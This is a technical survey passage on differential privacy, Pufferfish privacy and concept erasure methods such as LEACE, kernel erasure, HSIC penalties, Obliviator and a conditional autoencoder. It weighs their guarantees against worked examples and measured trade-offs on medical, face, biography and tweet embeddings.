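The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The readers used to detect tubes were logistic regression models or small neural networks trained on other patients.

| What the reader does | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
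|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detects a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detects a collapsed lung with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detects a collapsed lung with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A reader who knows only the diagnosis can detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. A reader of the LEACE release scored 0.804 overall and 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the embeddings do add information to the diagnosis. A holder who only compared 0.804 with 0.886 would wrongly conclude that they added nothing. An attack that scored above 0.886 would have proved that the release adds something, but a lower score doesn't show whether it does.

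LEACE also hurt the permitted task in the way the theory predicts. The linear model's AUROC for telling collapsed lungs with a tube from healthy lungs without one fell from 0.949 to 0.614. TC-LEACE raised it to 0.887 and recovered about three quarters of LEACE's overall loss. It did not improve privacy, though. Both methods are linear, and a neural network could find the tubes about equally well after either.

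Much of the leakage in the second row of the table therefore comes from the weakness of linear erasers and would occur even without the conflict between the two kinds of hiding. The conflict itself contributes less. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that would be released, which removes most of the estimation error, and tested a linear reader that was given the diagnosis. After LEACE, this reader scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, about chance. TC-LEACE lost this advantage on new patients, and among those without a collapsed lung the linear reader scored 0.651, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. Only about 100 of the X-rays used for fitting showed a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions.

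Subtracting from each embedding whatever tube status predicts about it made tubes easier to detect than leaving the embeddings unchanged. For a neural network given the diagnosis, the AUROC for detecting tubes rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and with embeddings from another medical network it rose from 0.803 to 0.946. The subtraction removes the whole average difference between patients with and without tubes, most of which comes from the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it therefore shifts those with a tube away from the rest.

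### Eighty-five pairs of facial features

He and colleagues tested how the strength of the link matters using 85 pairs of features from the CelebA photographs, with one feature in each pair as the permitted task and the other as the hidden property. The difference π₁ − π₀ ranged in size from 0 to 0.68, and smiling and high cheekbones were the most strongly linked pair. They repeated the test with embeddings from four general-purpose image networks.

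After LEACE, readers given the task label detected the hidden feature with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. Measured as AUROC above 0.5, between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage remained. Most of the remaining leakage was again nonlinear. With CLIP embeddings, a linear reader given the label had an average AUROC of 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 in the most strongly linked third.

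A holder could have predicted the loss of accuracy from measurements made before erasure. The formula from He et al., which uses only such measurements, accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the accuracy that linear users lost on comparisons between people who differ in the hidden feature. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss in the most strongly linked third of pairs. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, its accuracy advantage did not pass the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance.

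## What does differential privacy promise every reader?

Differential privacy, the guarantee Dwork and Naor settled for, bounds how much one person's record can change the release, no matter what readers infer from it.

### Central and local privacy

In the central version, a trusted holder has a database with one record per person and adds randomness to whatever it publishes. The release Z is ε-differentially private if, for every value z and any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record,

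P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′).

Here ε is on a natural-log scale, so one record can make an output at most 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

The holder usually adds Laplace noise to a count before publishing it. The probability density of this noise falls by a factor of e for every step of 1/ε away from zero. One record changes the true count by at most 1, so the record changes the density at any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

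The local version needs no trusted data holder, because each person randomizes their own record before sending it. X is then a single record, and the inequality must hold for any two values of it. For a yes-or-no question, people can give the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. Google, Microsoft and Apple have all collected user data with local methods, according to *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025).

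Both versions survive anything a reader does to the release. If a reader turns z into a conclusion c by some rule, then

P(c|x) = Σ P(c|z)P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · Σ P(c|z)P(z|x′) = e^ε · P(c|x′).

Side information W only changes how the reader gets from z to c, so the inequality holds for any W that doesn't include the random numbers used to generate the noise. The holder doesn't need to know W or the reader's method.

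### The insurer and the smoker

Suppose a study finds 1,500 cases of lung disease among 5,000 smokers and publishes the count at ε = 0.1. The noise typically shifts the 30% rate by about 0.3 percentage points. An insurer that had assumed a rate of 10% now raises the premium of Bob, who smokes but did not take part in the study.

The insurer has learned something about Bob's health, but the study's privacy guarantee still holds because the study had no record of his. Even if Bob had taken part, his record would have had little effect on the insurer's decision. If the insurer would have raised his premium with probability 20% had the study held a different record in place of his, that probability would be at most 22.1% with his own record.

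Differential privacy limits the consequences of contributing a record. It doesn't make the release independent of Bob's disease, and a study whose results were independent of every smoker's disease could not report that smoking causes disease.

### A cap on every guess

Local privacy limits what a reader can infer from one person's release. By Bayes' rule, seeing z multiplies the odds of attribute value a over a′ by P(z|a)/P(z|a′). Each probability is an average of P(z|x) over source values x. Local privacy keeps the values of P(z|x) within a factor of e^ε of one another, so their averages also differ by at most that factor. The odds on any attribute therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε, even for a reader who already has W.

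For a binary attribute with even odds, no reader's accuracy can exceed

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

The cap also applies to the permitted task, because the definition doesn't distinguish between what the holder wants to hide and what readers are supposed to learn. For the four equally likely nurses and doctors, a release that perfectly hides gender could still reveal every profession, but a locally private release at ε = 0.1 limits readers to 52.5% accuracy on both profession and gender.

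Local privacy is better suited to statistics about large groups. If 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, an analyst can correct for the false answers and estimate the share of yeses with a standard error of about one percentage point. At ε = 0.1, the same precision takes about 86 times as many people.

Stadler and colleagues show that local differential privacy implies least privilege, the requirement that a release reveal little beyond the answer to the task. The privacy cap holds for every pair of source values, so the highest probability of each release z over all source values is at most e^ε times its probability under any one of them. Summing these highest probabilities over z gives at most e^ε. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of that sum, so it is at most ε nats, or 1.44ε bits, and knowing Y cannot raise this limit.

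They conclude that least privilege can't offer more utility than differential privacy, as some researchers had hoped it would, because the same ceiling on utility applies to both. The ceiling does apply to both, but actual releases can fall far below it. The release that states the gender of one person in a hundred carries 0.01 bits about gender at a maximal leakage of only 0.014 bits. No value of ε makes this release differentially private, because a man can never produce the output "woman". A locally private release with ε equal to 0.014 bits could carry only about 0.00002 bits about gender. Least privilege can therefore allow much more utility for the same bound, though in this case only because it lets a few people's gender be revealed completely.

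### Leakage capacity

Saeidian and colleagues define the leakage capacity of a release as

C = ln max P(z|x)/P(z|x′),

where the maximum runs over every output and every pair of source values. A release is ε-locally private exactly when C is at most ε. Issa and colleagues had already shown that C is the most that any output can leak, by the pointwise measure, under any distribution of X. Leakage approaches C when nearly all the probability sits on the source value that makes z least likely. If z then appears, the probability of the value that best explains it rises by almost the whole ratio.

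Saeidian and colleagues' theorem on absolute disclosure prevention says that a release with finite capacity never makes any reader certain of any attribute. (As in their other results, the reader must not have ruled out any source value beforehand.) For an attribute that X determines, a reader's best guess is right with probability at most

1 / (1 + r·e^(−C)), with r = q/(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the reader first gave to the least likely source value. For a fair bit, r is 1 and the formula reduces to the cap above.

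The theorem guarantees very little about a whole database. The noisy count of sick smokers has a capacity of 500 nats, because the true count could be anything from 0 to 5,000. Because this capacity is finite, no reader ever becomes certain of anything, but the formula allows a reader to reach a confidence that differs from 100% only after more than 200 decimal places.

### Correlated records

Central privacy limits inferences about a single record much as local privacy does, if the records are independent. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a release is ε-differentially private exactly when it leaks at most ε about each record under every distribution with independent records.

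Suppose 100 villagers drink from one well, and either all of them carry an infection or none does. The data holder publishes a noisy count of infected villagers at ε = 0.1. A reader who wonders about one villager is comparing two databases that differ in 100 records, so the odds that the villager is infected can change by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000. The true count is either 0 or 100, and the noise has a standard deviation of 14. A reader who guesses "infected" whenever the published figure is above 50 is right 99.7% of the time.

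Correlation can also come from what others have already published. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a university lecture (Machanavajjhala, 2012), gives the example of a table with four noisy counts whose exact row and column totals are public. The totals leave only one unknown, so each noisy count provides a separate estimate of it, and averaging the four estimates cuts the typical error in half. With enough cells and exact totals, a reader can reconstruct a table precisely.

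The lecture takes its title from a 2011 theorem by Machanavajjhala and Daniel Kifer. Suppose a release lets readers tell k particular databases apart with probability above 1 − η. Then for any sensitive question with k possible answers, there is a distribution of the data under which all the answers are equally likely before the release, but a reader of the release can pick the right one with probability above 1 − η. The village is an example with k = 2. The theorem varies the distribution of the data, whereas Dwork and Naor kept it fixed and varied the side information.

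Telling a few databases apart is a very low standard of usefulness, and the noisy count easily meets it. With 5,000 people and ε = 0.1, a reader can use the count to distinguish databases with 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on up to 5,000 patients, with an error rate below one in ten million.

A holder who wants a guarantee under every possible distribution must therefore make all databases look alike, including one where everybody is sick and one where nobody is. This requires a leakage capacity of at most ε for the whole database. For the 5,000 smokers at ε = 0.1, it means adding Laplace noise with a scale of 50,000. Saeidian and colleagues find this less paradoxical because, if any distribution is possible, no feature of the data is predictable under all of them, so none counts as a fact about the population that the release should disclose.

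### The causal reply

Some researchers concluded from such examples that differential privacy tacitly assumes independent records. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) reply in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that it makes no such assumption if it is read as a statement about causes.

In one example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect her own record and, through Byron's genes, his record too. Changing Ada's genes might therefore change both records, and the effect on the output could be as large as 2ε. Changing only the record Ada submits would leave Byron's as it was, so the effect would be at most ε, however closely the family's genes are linked.

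Tschantz and his co-authors connect this to an older distinction between secrets about a person and secrets from a person. Ada's genes are a fact about her that she can't control and that relatives can reveal. Her survey entry comes from her, and differential privacy limits its effect. In statistical terms, it bounds a risk ratio, the factor by which changing the entry multiplies the probability of an outcome.

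I find no error in this reading, and it explains why both camps could be so confident about the same inequality.

It doesn't reduce what readers learn about Ada's genes, though. Even if she stays out of the survey, readers can still infer something about her genes from Byron's record. A holder who wants to hide a property needs to know what readers can infer, so the correlations matter.

### How much correlation is too much?

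Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, bound how far a reader's odds about one person can move when records are correlated but not identical. They describe the correlations with a matrix of how strongly each person's record influences each other person's. If every row sums to at most 1 − δ, no ε-differentially private release changes the odds about anyone by more than a factor of e^(2ε/δ).

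At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.4, and a reader can guess a fair binary attribute with at most 60% accuracy. At δ = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the limit rises to 88%. The bound is somewhat loose, since it gives 2ε for independent records when the true value is ε. But some dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable, and once the row sums exceed 1, the ratio between the two kinds of privacy can grow without limit. The mathematics resembles that of magnets, where slightly strengthening the links between neighboring atoms can suddenly align them all.

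Ghosh and Kleinberg also find that when records tend to agree with one another, as relatives' genes do, the worst release is the ordinary noisy sum. The danger therefore doesn't depend on a contrived way of publishing data.

Correlations between one person's attributes raise a similar problem for local privacy if each attribute goes through its own randomizer. Jayawardana and colleagues measured how much the noisy version of one attribute leaks about another in four datasets, covering face photographs, census incomes, heart patients and Australian social services. At ε = 1, most of these leaks were close to zero. They prove that such a leak cannot exceed the ε of the attribute it comes from.

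One attribute often leaked more about a second than the second leaked about the first. Among the heart patients, the noisy record of whether someone had cardiovascular disease could change the odds between two cholesterol levels by a factor of 1.40, while the noisy cholesterol level could change the odds of disease by a factor of only 1.19. Symmetric measures such as mutual information can't capture this difference, and they predicted the leaks poorly. Pairs of attributes with the same normalized mutual information could differ in leakage by about 0.6, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

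Jayawardana and colleagues bound the total leakage about an attribute by adding up the separate leaks from its neighbors. This worked well for gender in the face photographs but fails in general. If A is the XOR of two independent fair bits, the sum is zero, yet a reader who compares the noisy versions of both bits at ε = 1 gets A right 61% of the time. Adding the ε of every attribute gives a safe but much weaker bound.

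### Pufferfish and attribute privacy

A holder who knows roughly how the data are correlated can build that knowledge into the guarantee. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a framework for this called Pufferfish. The holder lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that readers should not be able to tell apart, and the distributions θ that might have produced the data. For every listed pair s and s′, every θ and every output z, the release must satisfy

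P(z|s,θ) ≤ e^ε · P(z|s′,θ).

By Bayes' rule, a reader whose prior is one of the listed distributions changes the odds between s and s′ by a factor of at most e^ε. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) therefore treats correlation as part of the adversary's prior knowledge.

Several earlier guarantees are special cases of this condition. It is perfect hiding when the secrets are the values of A, the list holds a single distribution, and ε is zero. Machanavajjhala shows that it is differential privacy when the secrets concern individual records and the list holds every distribution with independent records. If the list holds every possible distribution, the condition again requires enough noise to swamp the data.

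Most useful cases lie in between. If the holder knows that infections come in independent groups of at most 100 identical records, Laplace noise with a scale of 100/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 1,000, which would ruin a study of 5,000 people but barely affect a count in the millions. The guarantee fails if a group turns out to have 1,000 members.

The secret can also be a fact about the people in the data as a group. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of Pufferfish called attribute privacy, which protects a summary of a sensitive column, such as the share of an audience who are parents. Differential privacy is designed to allow the release of such summaries. This seems more reasonable for a finding about smokers in general than for one about a list of identifiable people, which an advertiser can target. Hogan and colleagues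 compare releasing a summary of such a list to revealing that the members of a particular science-fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer.

Suppose a company shows 10,000 people an advertisement featuring a toddler, and 5% of parents respond but only 1% of everyone else. An audience of only parents would produce about 500 responses, and one with no parents about 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 protects each individual's response but does not hide that difference of 400. Hiding it at ε = 0.1 would take noise with a scale of about 4,000, far more than the number of responses. Hogan and colleagues prove that any minimally useful advertising system leaks something about its audiences, even if it protects each person with differential privacy. Protecting individuals mainly means that an advertiser needs a larger campaign to learn the same thing.

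Pufferfish also has a weakness when the holder publishes more than once. Under differential privacy the parameters add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 together satisfy ε = 1. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that a Pufferfish release can leak nothing the first time and expose the entire dataset when the holder runs it again. The three-valued release that hid gender perfectly had a mild form of this defect.

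Bai and colleagues prove which extra conditions a Pufferfish release must meet for its parameters to add up in the same way. These conditions are inequalities like those of differential privacy. The paper also shows how to convert many existing differentially private algorithms into Pufferfish ones that meet the conditions. For Markov chains, sequences in which each record depends on the one before, the paper's algorithms performed significantly better than earlier ones.

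## What do concept erasure methods guarantee, and against which readers?

Local differential privacy would protect gender in the company's embeddings, but it would limit readers' accuracy on profession just as much. Concept erasure targets only the property to be hidden. The holder fits an eraser on people whose gender is known, and the eraser turns any embedding X into a release Z. Most erasers add no noise, and they differ mainly in which readers they can stop from recovering gender.

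Suppose each embedding X is a point in the plane. Women's embeddings lie at eight evenly spaced positions on a circle of radius 1, and men's lie at the same eight angles on a concentric circle of radius 2. All 16 points are equally likely, so X has 4 bits of entropy, one for gender (A) and three for the angle. Publishing only the angle would hide gender perfectly and keep 3 bits, which is H(X|A), the most that any perfectly hiding release can keep. This release pairs each woman's point with the man's point at the same angle, as perfect erasure functions do. Not every eraser can find it.

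### Linear readers

A linear reader scores each person by b + v·Z, a weighted sum of the numbers in the release plus a constant. A release is linearly guarded if no such reader achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss, such as log loss or squared error. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a release is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

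Suppose first that the averages are equal. For a convex loss ℓ, the average loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average score (Jensen's inequality), so

average loss ≥ Σ P(a) · ℓ(b + v·E[Z|A=a], a) = Σ P(a) · ℓ(b + v·E[Z], a).

The right-hand side is the loss of a reader that gives every input the same score, b + v·E[Z], so no linear reader can achieve a lower loss than the best constant score.

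For the converse, let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let q be the share of women. Under log loss, the best constant prediction is the probability q. Starting from that prediction, with v = 0, the slope of the average loss with respect to v is

E[(q − A)Z] = −Cov(Z,A) = −q(1 − q) · (E[Z|A=1] − E[Z|A=0]).

If the group averages differ, the slope is not zero, so a small change in v lowers the loss. A linearly guarded release must therefore have equal group averages, or equivalently zero covariance with A.

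The two circles have the same center, so the points are linearly guarded before any erasure. But a reader who computes the squared distance from the center, x₁² + x₂², can identify every person's gender.

Even a straight line can do better than chance here. A reader who guesses "man" whenever x₁ is greater than 1 is right about all eight women's points and three of the eight men's, or 69% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only linear readers trained to minimize a convex loss, because accuracy is not a convex loss. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, the ranking score they used for the chest X-rays. A logistic regression, which does minimize a convex loss, would give everyone a probability of 50% if fitted to all 16 points.

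### The LEACE formula

An eraser of the form Z = MX + b, where M is a matrix, gives linear guardedness exactly when M sends Cov(X,A) to zero. Many matrices do this, including those of several methods older than LEACE. LEACE chooses the one that changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance:

Z = X − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (X − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix. The factors act from right to left:

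- X − μ centers the embedding.
- Σ^(−1/2) whitens it, so that all directions have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
- Π keeps only the directions in which the whitened embedding covaries with A. There is one such direction for a two-valued property, and at most k − 1 for a property with k values.
- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the embedding to subtract from X.

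(If some direction has no variance at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of Σ^(−1/2).)

For gender, the formula amounts to computing the best linear score for "woman" and then moving the embedding parallel to the line between the two group averages until its score is average. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6, and that women and men differ on average only in x₁. LEACE leaves x₂ alone and replaces x₁ with 0.6x₂, the best linear guess at x₁ from x₂, which gives a mean squared change of 0.64. Setting x₁ to zero would also equalize the averages, but the mean squared change would be 1.

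The smaller change does not help a newly trained linear model, because both releases contain only x₂. He and colleagues cite a general result that erasers removing the same direction lead to identical predictions from linear models retrained without regularization. The smaller change matters more when an existing model keeps using the altered embeddings. For example, *LEACE* erases a concept from each layer of a language model in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

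The holder has to estimate μ, Σ and the covariance with A from a sample. The group averages are then exactly equal in that sample but only roughly equal among new people. According to He and colleagues, the remaining squared distance between the averages after whitening is proportional to d/n, for d dimensions and n people in the sample. Halving the distance takes four times as many people. For the same distance, 4,096-dimensional embeddings need over five times as many people as BERT's 768-dimensional ones.

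Nonlinear readers are a much larger problem than sampling error. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied linear erasure to gender in GloVe and BERT embeddings, but a nonlinear classifier still identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

### Readers that are linear in a feature space

Their classifier used a kernel, a function that takes two embeddings and returns the inner product of their feature lists. The feature list of an embedding x, written φ(x), is longer than x itself. For points in the plane, a quadratic kernel corresponds to six features, up to scaling: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A reader that is linear in these features can compute x₁² + x₂² and so tell the two circles apart. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

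Ravfogel and colleagues also performed the erasure in the feature space. They set up a game between a projection that removes one direction from the features and a linear classifier trained to predict gender from what remains. Solving the game directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they used an approximation with fewer features. They then trained a small neural network to turn an original embedding into one whose features match those left by the projection.

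The erasure hid gender from classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it. The researchers concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure was still an open problem.

In the circles example, erasing gender from the quadratic features removes x₁² + x₂² and leaves x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². Each remaining feature has the same average for women and men, so a reader that is linear in these features learns nothing about gender. But any reader that can square x₁ and x₂ and add the results can recover the erased feature.

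*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes this objection to kernel erasers in general. Linear erasure in a feature space stops only readers that are linear in that space, and would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

A stronger approach computes the features from the finished release Z and requires that their averages agree. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures how far a release is from this:

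HSIC(Z,A) = the sum of squared covariances between every feature of Z and every feature of A.

The features of A can simply be one indicator for each of its values. If a share q of people are women, the sum reduces to

HSIC(Z,A) = 2q²(1 − q)² · ‖E[φ(Z)|A=1] − E[φ(Z)|A=0]‖².

Computing the estimate doesn't require writing out the features. For a sample of n people, it is trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L are tables of kernel values for every pair of people and H is a matrix that subtracts averages.

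If the kernels are characteristic, meaning that the average features determine the whole distribution, then zero HSIC implies that Z and A are independent. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²) is characteristic. A linear kernel is not characteristic, and when it is used with indicators for A, HSIC is zero exactly when the release is linearly guarded. For the two circles, HSIC is zero with a linear kernel and about 0.037 with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1.

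A small positive HSIC is much harder to interpret. Simai and colleagues point out that rescaling a release changes its HSIC but not its mutual information with anything. Shrinking both circles tenfold cuts their HSIC by a factor of nearly 700, but a reader can still tell every woman from every man. A low HSIC therefore doesn't limit a reader's accuracy the way low mutual information does.

An eraser could lower HSIC by shrinking its output, so Simai and colleagues scale every release to the same length before computing the penalty. A holder who does this should publish the scaled version rather than the original, because the penalty cannot detect information stored in the length, such as gender in the circles example.

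### Density matching

For a two-valued property, the distance between average features in the HSIC formula is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Saillenfest and Lemberger minimize it directly, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels of different widths. Their eraser is an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged. The holder chooses how many dimensions to keep. The projection worked better when LEACE first removed the difference in averages, which the kernel distance does not explicitly target.

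Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT embeddings of biographies reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions kept, both accuracies fell to 54.1%.

A projection is easy to analyze but inflexible. In the circles example, no projection onto a line gives women and men the same distribution, since the men's points always spread twice as far. The holder would have to delete both dimensions, even though they could safely release the angle. Saillenfest and Lemberger found a similar problem with race labels on tweets. Even with only 15 dimensions left, classifiers predicted the label with 57.2% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, while accuracy in predicting the tweets' sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, which use neural networks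 as erasers, did better on both, with 53.7% accuracy for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

Deleting dimensions does have the advantage that nobody can reverse it. A reader who knows an invertible eraser can undo it and recover the original embedding, so the eraser hides nothing from that reader, even if ordinary classifiers do badly on its output. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with MiMiC, an invertible method that they used to shift the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B away from toxicity. New classifiers detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy in the altered states, 84.9% after the researchers reversed the change, and 86.8% in unaltered states.

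### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each round has two steps.

In the first step, a network with one hidden layer turns the current representation Xᵢ into a new one, Z. Training minimizes

HSIC(Z,A) − τ₁·HSIC(Z,X) − τ₂·HSIC(Z,Xᵢ) − τ₃·HSIC(Z,Y),

where the weights τ set how much the holder cares about preserving each kind of information. The first term pushes Z towards independence from gender. The others reward Z for staying related to the original embedding, to the current one and to profession. A holder without profession labels drops the last term, which makes the erasure unsupervised.

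The terms for X and Xᵢ are useful even when the holder has profession labels. HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence, so training can discard a weak pattern to improve the total. A pattern weakly related to profession may be more strongly related to the original embedding, which makes training more likely to preserve it.

The second step finds smooth functions of Z that covary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but have no covariance with the kernel features of A. This is an eigenvalue problem, so solving it requires no further training. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round. They expose information unrelated to gender, so the next network can preserve it more easily.

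The rounds continue until gender accuracy is close to chance. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same loss and no second step, gender accuracy stopped falling before it reached chance, whether the network had one hidden layer or four.

### What Obliviator costs

Akbari and colleagues tested the method on the Bias in Bios biographies and on tweets. The tweets' race label actually records dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. The two tweet tasks are to predict whether the mood is happy or sad (DIAL-Sentiment) and whether the tweet mentions another user (DIAL-Mention). After every round, they trained ten classifiers to recover the hidden property and recorded the highest accuracy. Plotting this against accuracy on the permitted task shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in how well the property can be recovered.

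Obliviator reached roughly chance level on all three datasets. On unmodified BERT embeddings with no task labels, the best competing method stayed above chance by 12 points for mentions, 9 for sentiment and 8 for biographies. With task labels and a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, these gaps were 12, 13 and 14 points.

For gender in the unmodified BERT embeddings, lowering accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total.

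In another test, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment went together in a sample of tweets, using embeddings from an emoji-prediction model called DeepMoji:

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race accuracy at 65% | With race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
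| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

The sad tweets had the opposite mix. Erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated and by more than 14 when they were strongly related. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of HSIC, but the link between race and sentiment must also account for some of it. In the last row, if the sample has as many happy tweets as sad ones, 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and only 20% in the other. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, predictions independent of race can then be right at most 70% of the time on data with the same mix, however well anyone estimates HSIC.

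For the biographies, erasure reduced accuracy at predicting profession less on embeddings from the newer models DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama 3.2 than on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between them. Their fairness figures support this. Before erasure, the share of women a classifier assigned to each profession differed from the share of men by 0.0204 on average over 28 professions, or 0.57 in total. If the true shares differ by about as much, the same counting argument allows gender-independent predictions to be about 86% accurate, more than the roughly 80% that classifiers achieve on the original BERT embeddings. The link between gender and profession would therefore not force any loss of accuracy.

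The same figures cast doubt on whether the erasure was complete. Predictions from a release independent of gender would have a difference of zero, but after Obliviator the average difference on BERT embeddings was 0.0147, or 0.41 summed over all professions. If women and men were equally common, someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender with about 60% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues don't state the gender accuracy at the point where they measured this difference, so the measurement may come from an unfinished run. For mentions, the difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006, close to the zero that independence would give.

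Akbari and colleagues do not claim a theorem for the trained eraser. Its loss function is non-convex, and they call a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues keep the HSIC penalty for hiding the property but drop HSIC as a measure of what to preserve. Two releases can have the same HSIC with X and different mutual information, so maximizing HSIC may favor patterns that suit the kernel over those that carry the most information. Instead, they use the reconstruction described earlier, and train the encoder that makes Z together with the decoder to minimize

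mean squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z,A).

Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder doesn't have to store it. In the circles example, the encoder can output only the angle, and the decoder can rebuild each point from the angle and the gender. The method never uses profession labels.

Their theorem assumes that training succeeds completely. As shown earlier, a perfectly hiding release keeps H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) bits about X. If the decoder rebuilds X exactly from Z and A, the second term is zero and the release keeps the maximum, H(X|A) bits. They call such a release perfectly nonlinearly guarded.

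This definition protects people only through independence from A, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. The theorem shows that exact reconstruction makes an independent release as informative as possible.

### When the assumptions fail

Simai and colleagues also assume that X consists of A and an independent remainder U, which is the angle in the circles. Within each group, X and U then correspond one to one, so H(X|A) = H(U), and the release keeps everything except the hidden property.

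Biographies don't fit this assumption if U is meant to include profession, because women and men are distributed differently across professions. The encoder may then be unable to satisfy both conditions. In the earlier example with two kinds of embedding per group, split 1/2 and 1/2 among women but 3/4 and 1/4 among men, only a random release could hide gender and keep the full 0.91 bits. This encoder is deterministic, so to allow exact reconstruction it must give the two kinds within each group different values. Those values then reveal something about gender, because their frequencies differ between women and men.

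In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made A depend more and more strongly on one of the three numbers in U. A classifier's accuracy at predicting A stayed at chance (25%) throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the release, while the related one gradually became harder to recover. This is how an eraser should behave when the assumption fails, but the data had only three underlying dimensions.

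They state that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the ideal conditions, which training on a finite sample may not meet. For imperfect reconstruction, they prove a weaker result. If the mean squared error is at most ε, and a small error in X causes an error at most L times as large in U, then U can be recovered from Z and A with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. This result protects only usefulness, and they prove no matching limit on what readers learn about A when the penalty is small but not zero.

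Their own test shows that the eraser removed most of the dependence on race but not all of it. The test compares the HSIC of held-out releases with the values obtained after shuffling the race labels. If the releases were independent of race, it should reject independence in about one sample in 20. With samples of 1,000 tweets from DIAL-Mention, it rejected independence in none of 20 samples. With samples of 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 for DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 for DIAL-Sentiment. For the original BERT embeddings, it rejected independence every time, even with 1,000 tweets.

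### Measured trade-offs

Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on embeddings of biographies from four language models. They trained each eraser five times and kept the run with the best trade-off. The table compares accuracy on profession when accuracy on gender is about the same. Each Obliviator range runs from the result without profession labels to the result with them.

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession, conditional autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
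|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Without erasure, accuracy on profession was 80.5% for BERT, 84.8% for DeepSeek and 83.4% for Llama. The Llama comparison is the least demanding because accuracy on gender was still 9 points above the 53.7% share of men.

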